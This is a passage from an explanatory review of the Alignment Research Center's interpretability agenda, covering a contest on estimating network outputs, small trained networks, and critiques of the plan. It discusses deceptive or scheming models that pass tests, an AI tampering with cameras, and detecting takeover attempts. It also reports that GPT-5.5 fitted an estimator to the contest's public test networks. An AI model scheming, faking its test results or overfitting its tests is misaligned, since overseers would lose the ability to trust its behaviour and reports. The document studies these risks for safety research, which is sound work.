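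The size of the budget also mattered. After Phase 1 closed, jamesrahenry compared a simple formula-based method with sampling on a grid of five widths and seven depths, giving both the same amount of computation. The formula-based method did better in shallow networks, while sampling did better in deep ones. The depth at which they tied rose from below 24 at width 64 to 48 or more at width 1,024. At width 256 and depth 32, the two were almost exactly equal.

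That seems to conflict with how badly formulas did in the contest, but the grid limited sampling to the computation the formula-based method used, about 512 runs at width 256. The contest allowed more than a hundred times as many runs, and sampling benefits from every extra one. A formula-based method can use extra computation only by tracking more about the distribution, such as higher-order cumulants, and that helped little at depth 32. One team calculated that even a bell-curve method given the true means and covariances at every layer would have come only about fifth.

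ARC still thought cumulant methods would probably beat evenly spread samples in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), which reports a meeting with entrants during Phase 1. In deep networks, activations increasingly vary along only a few directions as depth grows, and ARC's favoured idea was to spend more computation on those directions.

### Phase 2: wider and shallower

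For Phase 2, the organisers switched to networks of width 1,024 with 16 hidden layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If ARC's conjecture is right, this alone makes the error of the K = 3 algorithm about 500 times smaller. The organisers still expected 16 layers to be deep enough to cause problems for these methods.

The fullest public account is *Everything we tried* (2026) by 504aldo, a one-person team that stood around tenth on the public leaderboard when it published its method in September. 504aldo started from ARC's covariance propagation example, which had an error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. The natural next step was ARC's published K = 3 algorithm, but at this size it would have needed 3.7 times the budget.

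The algorithm needs so much computation because of how it stores third-order cumulants. Each ReLU layer adds a departure from a bell curve, and the algorithm carries each layer's contribution separately through the later layers. At every layer, it must update each contribution so far with several multiplications of large matrices, and by the end there are up to 15 contributions. Dropping one of them made the final error about four times worse.

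504aldo therefore looked for ways to do nearly the same calculation more cheaply:

| Version | Mean squared error | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's covariance propagation example | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| Third-order cumulants, with fewer multiplications | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| Fourth-order cumulants approximated from covariances | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
| Contributions from older layers compressed | 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 38% |
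| Faster matrix multiplication and other savings | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

The second version uses algebra that gives the same answer as ARC's method with about four multiplications per contribution instead of seven. The third uses the observation that part of the fourth-order cumulant information the algorithm needs is nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. 504aldo fitted the constants on eight public networks and does not know why the relation holds. The compression works because a contribution becomes concentrated in fewer directions as it passes through more layers, which resembles the idea ARC had described.

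The final version scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. The contest's grader measured the error, but 504aldo made the comparison with sampling, and plain sampling is a weak baseline. If Team Puffi's sampler from Phase 1 had kept its sevenfold advantage at this shape, the lead would still be about 30-fold. Adding some sampling to the cumulant method didn't help, because the sampler would have needed at least 33 times less variance, and the best realistic reduction was 1.5-fold.

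On 10 September the leaders were doing better than 504aldo. They had slightly lower errors and used about 15% of the budget, so their scores were about half of 504aldo's. 504aldo could not work out how they did it, and guessed that they tracked more of the fourth-order cumulants in some form that took less computation. Submissions stayed open for another five weeks, during which several entrants copied 504aldo's code and at least one improved it slightly.

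### Where each approach wins

Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. According to one entrant's post on AIcrowd's forum, the winners were to be announced on 15 November. But as of early December, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published final results for either phase, so the winning methods, the prizes and ARC's comments on them are not yet known.

The rankings may also change when the entries run on new networks. One entrant calculated that the 50 public networks in Phase 1 were unusually easy, to a degree that a random draw would produce about one time in 500. That could reorder entries with similar scores, but it is unlikely to reverse differences as large as these:

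| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Evenly spread directions | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ (skye_nygaard) | no published score |
| The same, corrected with cumulants | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ (Team Puffi) | no published score |
| Cumulants alone | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (*Stabilizing cumulant propagation*) | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ (504aldo) |

The entries are scores, and every method in the last three rows had the benefit of heavy tuning.

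Cumulant methods beat sampling by a large margin when the network is much wider than it is deep, as ARC's theorem predicts. Sampling wins when depth is a substantial fraction of width and the compute budget is large. ARC's expectation was about the best possible algorithm, so a few weeks of Phase 1 entries cannot refute it, but they do not support it for networks of that shape. The Phase 2 figures support it for a shape that the organisers chose to favour cumulant methods. They also support ARC's belief that its published algorithms had a lot of room for improvement, since one person made the K = 3 calculation more accurate than its first practical version while using almost fifteen times less compute.

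### Entries written by language models

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, and said that seeing how well this works was one reason for holding the contest. It had turned part of its research into improving a number, a kind of task that models are getting good at. It was less sure that it could learn anything general from entries that models had mostly written. The guidelines for the algorithmic prize therefore ask entrants to disclose how they used a model and to mark any of its explanations that they haven't checked.

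According to jamesrahenry, entrants disclosed in nearly every write-up from the last wave of Phase 1 that language models had run most of the experiments under human direction. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. For the calibrated entry in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text. Another entrant, who wrote an 82-page report, never edited any code by hand and suggested using the contest as a standing test for new models.

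Relying on the models sometimes led to mistakes. One entrant reported that GPT-5.5 had fitted an estimator to the public test networks, and that a second model caught this in an audit. Another, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, trained a network to carry out the propagation and ran about ninety experiments on a mechanism meant to improve it. The mechanism turned out to contribute nothing, though it used 61% of the computation.

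Agreement between entrants is also harder to interpret because they relied heavily on the same few models. Two teams separately arrived at the same 66,048 directions, and jamesrahenry took this as a sign that the structure was real. The 82-page report's author suspected that entrants had converged on similar methods partly because they were asking similar models.

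## Can the methods explain even a tiny trained network?

Every network in ARC's contest had random weights, which keep most high-order cumulants small enough to ignore. Training can make some of them large.

### What training changes

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips that come out as +1 or −1, and three neurons hold x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Each neuron averages 0, and no two of them are correlated. A method that tracks only means and covariances therefore treats them as three independent coin flips and estimates the average of their product as 0, but the product is always 1. Three neurons in a wide random network almost never have a relation this strong, but training can create one if it lowers the loss.

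Tracking every third-order cumulant would fix this example, but it would miss a similar dependence among ten neurons, any nine of which look independent. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 280 quadrillion groups of ten, too many to check. The advice that the Alignment Research Center hopes to supply would have to identify the few groups that matter, but nobody knows yet what that advice should look like or how to tell when it is complete.

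### Counting what is left to explain

Surprise accounting, ARC's test of whether an explanation is complete, adds up two kinds of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The explanation is surprising to the extent that it includes facts that could easily have been otherwise. Without counting this surprise, one could "explain" anything by listing what happened.

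ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. Seven AND and OR gates combine the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value is left. Another seven gates do the same with the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines the two results. Some values also pass through NOT gates, which reverse them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

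| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow one too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR of two unrelated values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE carries only 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1. The NOT gates at corresponding places in the two halves always differ at the inputs and always match after that. This pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%, but stating it takes 15 bits, so it hardly improves the total. There is also a second pattern, in which one half has an AND wherever the other has an OR. Together, the two patterns make the halves exact opposites, so the OR of the two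 is always TRUE.

A random circuit of this shape has a 2⁻²³ chance (about one in eight million) of having all 23 features, so finding one by random search takes 23 bits of selection. The total surprise is no more than 23 bits, so the explanation is complete by ARC's standard, and there is no reason to expect a better one. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorizes facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

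In 2024 ARC also tried a heuristic explanation on a small transformer trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had proved lower bounds on its accuracy. ARC's explanation roughly followed one of their proofs but approximated the error terms where the proof had to assume the worst case, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's bound did. This shows the advantage of heuristic explanations over proofs, but random sampling is much harder to outperform.

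### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks, some with as few as 8 weights. Many interpretability researchers were lowering their ambitions at the time. A month earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems of direct use for safety. Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. ARC thinks ambitious interpretability research has focused too much on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

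AlgZoo has four families of models, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, which is the third position for the list 3, 9, 5. The models in this family are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few neurons using the same weights at every step. At the end, the network scores each position and answers with the one that scored highest. A network with d neurons that reads a list of n numbers has d + d² + nd weights.

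| Weights | Neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | How far ARC got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 | full explanation |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 5 of the 16 neurons |

With two numbers, the task is to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the smallest network led it to a handmade version that is always right and shows how the trained one works. The handmade network reads the numbers x₀ and x₁ in turn and has two neurons, A and B. After the first number, A holds x₀ if it is positive and B holds −x₀ if that is positive, and otherwise they hold 0, so A − B is always x₀. After the second, A holds x₁ − x₀ and B holds x₀ − x₁, again with 0 in place of a negative value. For the list 3, 5, A goes from 3 to 2 and B stays at 0. The first position's score is A − B = 2 and the second's is B − A = −2, so the network correctly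 chooses the first.

The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In four regions, the network answers correctly as long as the right one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The line where the network switches between answers lies in the other two, where a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the line slightly, so the network is wrong on the thin slivers between it and the correct line. The slivers make up about one in 13,000 of all inputs (1 in 2π × 2,048), which closely matches the measured error rate.

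This calculation took a handful of operations, whereas random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them,
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions,
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate. ARC did not measure that amount, so its claim of a full explanation relies partly on judgement.

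Checking regions one by one soon stops working because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list, and the surprise would exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. This approach produced two estimates of the accuracy, one needing more computation than the other. It roughly matched random sampling. ARC also built a handmade version that is right 99.99% of the time.

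### Where ARC stopped

Checking regions was infeasible for the network with 432 weights, so ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions. The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For the list 3, 9, 5, neuron 2 has the values 0, 3, 9 and neuron 4 has the values 3, 6, 0, so their sums are 3, 9, 9.

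Three more neurons use these two. Neuron 7 compares the newest number with the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 make similar comparisons, but with the maximum of a list that leaves out one recent number. Such maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network of 22 neurons that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

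ARC couldn't explain most of the other 11 neurons, which have many strong connections and no obvious function. It also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those of its handmade network, and it had no way to account for the errors in its approximations, which are larger for more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has some understanding of how the network works but no good estimate of how often the network is right.

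Random sampling is hard to match on this network. One run takes about 3,000 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about three million and give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. An estimator with no information about the network would start from 10%, the chance of guessing one of ten positions. ARC has challenged others to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. A method could get a single number right by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably and measuring the method's average error over many such versions.

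ARC also argues that understanding a large language model practically requires understanding these networks, because a language model can easily do the same tasks. It might do them in a simpler way, but it would be odd if its billions of weights were easier to explain than 432 weights.

### Attempts by others

Several outsiders have worked on the 432-weight network. One found that four of its neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the state of the neurons moves along a spiral after a large number, so the angle shows how long ago that number appeared. A smaller correction shows whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. The network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are replaced with zeros, so its mistakes come from the smaller numbers.

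Someone then asked for an estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing these correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. The second outsider made some progress by working out which neurons are active after each large input. While that pattern holds, the rest of the computation is linear and easy to analyse. But this did not lead to an estimate either.

A participant in ARC's contest later reported a full solution, in a summary written by Claude. In this account, the network errs only when two numbers with neighbouring ranks are too close together, and adding up these errors gives an accuracy of 0.953019, the same figure that sampling gives. An accuracy deduced from the weights should not match a sampled one to six decimal places, because even a million random samples would leave an error of about 0.0002. The most likely explanation is that both figures came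 from the same inputs, in which case the method sorted observed mistakes into types rather than predicting them. The code was private, so others could not check the result. Nobody appears to have published a solution that meets ARC's challenge.

### Training only the last layer

ARC has also studied random networks in which only one part is trained. *Competing with sampling* describes an MLP with one very wide hidden layer and a single output. The first layer of weights is random, while the second can have any values, including trained ones. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because the second layer could be chosen so that the largest cumulants are of high order.

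ARC instead looks at f, the network's value just before the final nonlinear function. Knowing the cumulants of f would be enough to estimate the average output. A polynomial in the inputs approximates f well, and there is a formula for the cumulants of a polynomial in terms of its coefficients. Suppose f had only first-degree terms, with coefficients bᵢ, and second-degree terms, with coefficients Aᵢⱼ in a symmetric table. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the third cumulant of f is

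6 Σ bᵢAᵢⱼbⱼ + 8 Σ AᵢⱼAⱼₖAₖᵢ.

Each sum adds up products of three coefficients over all values of the shared indices. A realistic f has terms of every degree, each with its own table of coefficients, so the formula becomes an infinite series of such sums.

This leaves two problems, finding the tables and adding up the series. ARC solved the first by supplying the tables as advice. The tables fit within the permitted length if the sampling budget to be matched is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and ARC believes a program could learn them while the network trains. As of November 2025, the second problem was only partly solved. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to add up enough of the series by brute force. Otherwise it needs a fast way to compute the sums and to recognize the ones too small to matter, and ARC was still working on both.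 Even a full solution would cover only networks with one hidden layer, random first-layer weights and bell-curve inputs, and it might be slower than sampling in practice.

In December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported a result that also holds for worst-case weights. Their mechanistic estimator for the output covariance of a chain of linear operations beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. A deep network without its nonlinear functions is such a chain, so the result would apply to it however it was trained. But a single layer can do everything such a network can.

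### Advice as compression

ARC's main idea for general trained networks is that structure makes an object easier to compress. For example, writing out in full the circuit that always outputs TRUE takes 45 bits, one for each of the 15 gates and one for each of the 30 places where there could be a NOT. Someone who knows the pattern needs only the 22 bits that describe one half. The 23 bits saved equal the surprise of the complete explanation.

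In Neyman's version of the plan, ARC would first find an estimator that works without advice on any program that cannot be compressed much, hoping that methods for random weights extend to all such programs. For programs that can be compressed, ARC would then give the estimator advice in the form of a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds the original. The estimator would check this advice and then analyse the shorter program instead.

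Hilton describes a variant in which the advice specifies a probability distribution over weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. For example, if half of a network's neurons were copies of the other half, sampling from the distribution could consist of drawing one half at random and copying it. ARC's methods for random networks might then work with this distribution in place of the usual one.

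ARC doesn't think either version works quite as stated. A network could first apply a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights, then use the result to control everything else it does. The result might have a simple structure even though the weights look random, in which case the advice should compress the result rather than the weights.

Researchers must also choose between short descriptions of a network and fast ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe it completely, but rebuilding the network from them means repeating all the training. The author tentatively suggests using a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

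### Watching the structure form

Compressing a network's finished weights could be far harder than training the network was, which is another reason ARC plans to record structure during training. In 2024 it sketched a procedure that starts with a generic explanation containing adjustable settings, such as whether each pair of places in the circuit is marked "same" or "different". Gradient descent would adjust these settings to lower the total surprise while the network trained.

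ARC now hopes that whenever the model learns a fact, the advice gains it too. Suppose a model discovers that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the advice contains the same fact, the estimated probability of a catastrophe will rise when the model plans to use the chemical, even if no human knows about the danger. Some people have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest, and *A Mike's-Eye View* calls that very loosely correct.

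The author also suspects that a record of how a network came about and a short program that would produce it may be nearly the same thing, though ARC doesn't fully understand the link. Neyman was less sure that a program monitoring the training would have enough time to find the compression, but he thought the direction was worth exploring.

ARC has published no example of either idea working on a trained network. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC wants an exhaustive understanding and can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", presumably because people worked out the explanations of the smallest AlgZoo models by hand. He said that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us", and he doubts that any other approach to interpretability can handle them either. His colleague wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge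 red flag".

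## Could explanations be found for a large model at an affordable cost?

ARC cannot yet explain a trained network with 432 weights, and the largest language models have trillions. Even a method that could explain the small network would be useful only if its cost grew no faster than the cost of training. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

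In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three steps: formalizing explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular output fits one. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. It had no simple reason to think that finding explanations was feasible, and called that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

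### What to explain and what to accept

David Matolcsi made the fullest case against this step in 2025, in the same series as his objections to anomaly detection and low probability estimation. ARC recommended the series to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans.

In the plan as Matolcsi knew it, the program that builds an explanation alongside training can use only a fixed amount of computation, some acceptable percentage of what training uses. The score that the program tries to improve therefore has to direct it to the parts of the model that matter before that computation runs out. ARC calls this problem capacity allocation.

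Some of a model's behavior can't be explained from the model alone. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events such as the 2008 election, which its weights don't record in any useful form. The explanation should accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training data, which ARC calls an empirical regularity. But a program that can accept brute facts could also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to", and a deceptive model would show the same pattern in testing. The score must therefore reward breaking this claim down into smaller ones, such as that the model seeks power and that behaving well in tests helps it get power, while still allowing the "Obama" pairing as a brute fact.

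The program could also explain more than the model knows. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has never connected them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But a program rewarded for such discoveries might use up its compute working out Newton's theory and never get to the deception. Limiting the program to facts about the model's own thinking wouldn't help much, because a model may be no better at explaining its habits of mind than people are at explaining theirs.

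Matolcsi was again unsatisfied by ARC's usual reply that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. He pointed out that asking what a network understands makes no sense for the tiny networks ARC was then studying.

ARC also considered attaching a catastrophe detector to the model and explaining only why the detector does not go off. In principle, ARC could then ignore every part of the model irrelevant to catastrophes. Matolcsi, who worked on the theory of this version, said that nobody had a plan for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

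Explanations that rely on goals raise a similar problem. He expects food on the shelves of his local store because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, and he couldn't explain this briefly without mentioning their goals. An explanation of a model that deals with people and other AI systems will need similar steps. But if the whole explanation is that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it applies equally well to an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. He didn't know how much of an explanation could safely rely on goals.

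The search for an explanation would also have to start during pretraining, when a language model gets most of its abilities but only learns to predict text. The explanation would have to develop alongside the model and be general enough to account later for anything the model does. If a company keeps refining a base model from 2024 instead of training from scratch, no explanation will have been developed during that model's pretraining. As Matolcsi understood it, this could be fatal to the plan, or ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model, which would greatly increase the cost.

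He also doubted that short explanations always exist. While he was at ARC, the team looked for simple heuristic arguments for famous mathematical statements and could usually find one. It found none for the Hadamard conjecture, which holds that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true when he wrote. ARC therefore had to believe that it was false or that everyone had missed a simple reason for it, which he called awkward for the foundation of an alignment plan. One conjecture is weak evidence about trained networks, but ARC's hope of finding explanations efficiently relies on their being not much longer than what they explain.

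### The comparison with training

A commenter defending the plan under Matolcsi's post replied that the same worries would apply to training itself. A language model doesn't have enough weights to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on, so it has to compress some facts into general rules and store others, such as Obama's name, individually. Nobody designs a procedure for deciding which facts to compress. Training starts with an implicit preference among possible models, updates it on data, and gets the trade-off right by lowering the loss.

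ARC hopes to find a loss for explanations that parallels training, so that an explanation treats something as a brute fact only if training does too. Intentional deception would not count as a brute fact, because a model that deceives intentionally does so by reasoning, which an explanation can describe.

Matolcsi wasn't persuaded. He found it unsurprising that a preference for simple models, combined with evidence, would divide up a model's capacity sensibly. But such a preference doesn't necessarily exclude scheming models. A good explanation has to include the scheming, even though it is irrelevant to the model's performance and including it doesn't make the description simpler. The explanation must also leave out the countless other things irrelevant to performance. He could not see what kind of preference among explanations would do both.

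I think this was a strong objection to the plan as it then stood. If a model schemes on one input in a billion, an explanation that omits the scheming will still account for the model's average loss almost perfectly. The analogy with training gives a reason to expect explanations of the behavior that training rewards, but scheming is dangerous because it barely affects the training loss.

### Explaining everything

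Christiano returned to the thread in 2026, after rejoining ARC, and said that ARC no longer thinks it needs capacity allocation for explanations of computation. ARC now thinks it should explain everything in a purely computational system, with no outside data.

His example is chess. ARC used to suppose that the value of a queen, about nine pawns, might count as an empirical regularity. Christiano found this scary, because if the queen's value could be a brute fact, so could "the model tells the truth". ARC now expects to be able to deduce how much losing the queen lowers a given player's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

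Although that sounds more demanding than what Matolcsi had objected to, it might not be, because ARC no longer wants a separate argument for each question. In line with the matching sampling principle, it hopes for a single π, about as long as the list of the network's weights, that helps with typical questions about the network. A question that takes n bits to specify may need about n more bits of advice.

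π leaves out the unstructured detail in a network's behaviour, which the estimator handles by using more computation. So the program that writes π doesn't have to decide which questions matter most. It has to record the network's structure, which includes any scheming, whether or not the scheming affects the loss.

The facts about apples and the Moon, by contrast, come from the data. Christiano agrees that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. He would learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, which he thinks would include at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. He would also prefer simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", which takes only a tiny set of the model's weights to represent. A learner with this preference would not adopt "the model always behaves nicely" as a fact about the data, because it is about as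 complicated as the model itself.

This seems to me to answer the objection that the plan had no way to choose what to explain. But it assumes that a record about the size of the network can hold all its structure, and that a program can write this record with an amount of computation comparable to training. ARC has not done this for any trained network. Christiano acknowledges that the change makes the plan look a lot more ambitious, but sees it as an advantage that the new claims are easier to falsify. If ARC fails to explain a purely computational system, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

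### Does the plan rest on the right idea?

In October 2024, Dmitry Vaintrob criticized the overall structure of ARC's research program. Hilton had published an overview of it with a diagram of how its parts were meant to support one another. Heuristic explanations were at the base, with anomaly detection and low probability estimation above them, and scalable alignment at the top.

Vaintrob thought ARC's questions about statistical independence were productive, but saw no results that justified treating them as the foundation for everything else. He compared the diagram to one Stephen Wolfram might draw, with cellular automata (simple grid-based programs) at the base and all of physics on top. Cellular automata may be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the foundation of physics. He also wanted ARC to test its assumptions on more realistic examples. ARC had no guess,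 for instance, about what to treat as independent when explaining how an image network recognizes or generates the random texture of a cat's fur.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC started working on heuristic explanations, and didn't claim to have fully rebutted it. He was comfortable defending the claim that explanations should be mathematical, rather than stories people tell about what parts of a network do. He thought something like surprise accounting was a promising way to judge explanations, and that independence assumptions were a reasonable best guess, though ARC shouldn't be too attached to them. He thought ARC had spent too long on more specific requirements, such as the properties of an ideal estimator in its early papers.

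His first reason for seeking mathematical explanations instead of verbal ones is that a sufficiently advanced AI will have concepts that people have no words for, and current models may have some already. He also argued that gradient descent is a simple, automatic rule that produces enormously complicated networks, so a simple, automatic procedure might be able to explain them. This argument wouldn't work for brains, because no such procedure built them. He noted that research on interpretability (understanding how networks work internally) had so far done little better than simple baselines on practical tasks, so it was also unproven.

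Vaintrob objected to that last standard, arguing that by the same measure Darwin's theory would have earned no credit until someone used it to breed better crops. He thought useful mathematics usually comes from studying particular systems and then generalizing, as when physicists noticed that different materials behave alike near certain phase transitions and only later built a general theory. Hilton replied that their views were similar, and pointed to ARC's work on a small transformer that picks the largest number in a list.

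Vaintrob later withdrew part of his criticism in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, but he still thinks ARC hasn't adequately explained why statistics and proof should share a theory. He writes that cats' coats also follow predictable statistical patterns, and nobody concludes that there must be a combined theory of statistics and cats.

ARC's results since then have weakened his complaint for random networks, but not for trained ones.

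### Inputs that nobody can write down

ARC's theorem about random networks assumes that inputs follow a known bell curve, but nobody can write down the distribution of requests that people send to a chatbot.

One way around the problem of empirical regularities is to let a trained generator supply the inputs and a catastrophe detector judge the outputs, which makes the probability of a catastrophe a fully formal question. But this only moves the problem to the generator, as a discussion under Matolcsi's post brought out. The generator learned from real data, so explaining its behaviour runs into the same regularities.

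ARC's current answer is to learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic analysis only for the model. ARC says this probably requires assuming something about the form of the input distribution, for example that it is a normal distribution with unknown mean and covariances, or the output of an image generator with random weights.

A simple case shows what ARC stands to gain. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input, a single number, exceeds 3. The inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown centre, which is actually 0, so the true probability of misbehaviour is 0.00135. Counting how often the model misbehaves on 10,000 samples gives an estimate that is typically off by about 27%. Using the same samples to estimate the centre, then calculating the probability of exceeding 3, gives an error of about 3%. Counting would need nearly 70 times as many samples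 to be as accurate.

For rare events, a wrong assumption about the inputs can do more harm than a shortage of samples. In the same case, if one input in a hundred really came from a bell curve three times as wide, the true probability would be about 0.0029, but the calculation would still give roughly 0.00135, however many samples it used. Counting how often the event occurs would eventually give the right answer. A richer description of the inputs could include the wider curve, but only if somebody allowed for that possibility.

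If a model solves problems with a Python interpreter, its success depends on the interpreter, which is not in its weights. Matolcsi thought an explanation limited to the model's own beliefs would show only why the model expects to succeed. In response, Christiano proposed in 2026 to include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator correctly evaluates expressions typed into it, and to learn these facts by ordinary machine learning.

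Little of this work has gone beyond an outline. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it has spent "very little time" thinking concretely about real data. It thinks the subject recently went from a problem it didn't know how to approach to a set of bounded technical questions it hasn't got around to. These questions still require too much background to hand over to outside academics. Christiano thinks ARC can safely leave them until it knows whether it can explain computation at all. That order makes sense if explaining computation is the harder part, but nobody has tested whether it is.

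### What should a model be aligned to?

When Christiano announced his return to ARC, one reader objected that even a complete explanation of a model might not reveal whether it was aligned. Judging whether an employee did what a manager intended requires knowing why the manager asked, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether changed circumstances justified departing from the request. Because the same action can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, the reader argued that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves and what happens in the world, and cannot be determined from the weights alone. Mechanistic analysis could still give strong assurance about narrower questions, such as whether a system concealed information or took an irreversible step without confirmation.

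ARC accepts much of this. Its 2026 account of the agenda treats "something to align to" as a separate ingredient, meaning a well-defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, even if it is too slow to use in practice. Its writer considers this the most neglected part of the work and expects it to be years before ARC can test any technique for it. The version he finds most plausible is an AI that helps users according to their current preferences and, on hard questions, defers to what they would conclude later. Training would then have to reward the AI for making the world better by the user's eventual judgement, but not for influencing that judgement.

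Christiano thinks an estimator could be useful without any definition of alignment. Someone could use it to estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. That estimate should jump when a model begins trying to take over, even though the estimator would never report the attempt itself. This fails if the model could take over in a way that no investigation would expose. One could instead estimate what a thorough investigation would find with every AI system shut down. Christiano thinks reliable answers to that kind of question would provide most of what ARC wants, but he doesn't consider the approach bulletproof.

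ARC would also have to refer to the hidden causes of what people observe, such as the diamond itself rather than pictures of it. Christiano has ideas about how to do this but says they are far from a complete story. ARC therefore agrees that explanations don't provide the standard, but it holds that many useful standards can refer to things people could in principle check.

### What would a partial success be worth?

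The ARC researcher who told Matolcsi that anomaly detection was mainly a proof of concept thought the work could be useful even if the whole plan didn't succeed. He expected a convincing theory of explanation for neural networks to be useful in the same way as a complete human understanding of them.

Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting, but asked for an application that avoided the problem of real data. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The one exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they didn't find especially compelling. This weakens the defence, because even the more modest goal depends on work that ARC has hardly begun.

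Matolcsi expected that if the work produced anything, it would be a useful technique discovered along the way. He compared this to sparse autoencoders, which came out of interpretability research and break a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If this was all ARC achieved, he thought people should judge it by the same standards as other interpretability work and not hold its larger ambitions against it.

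Those standards were changing as he wrote. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team on negative results for sparse autoencoders in practical tasks, and on the team's decision to give them lower priority. The team's pragmatic turn later that year started from a point similar to Hilton's remark about baselines, but the team lowered its ambitions for understanding networks, while ARC decided that it needed a much stricter kind of understanding.

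Christiano says he understands why people would want to do something more pragmatic, since ARC's program and ambitious interpretability are both extremely hard. But he groups less ambitious interpretability with the existing alignment methods that ARC's work is meant to back up.

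## How has ARC judged its own progress?

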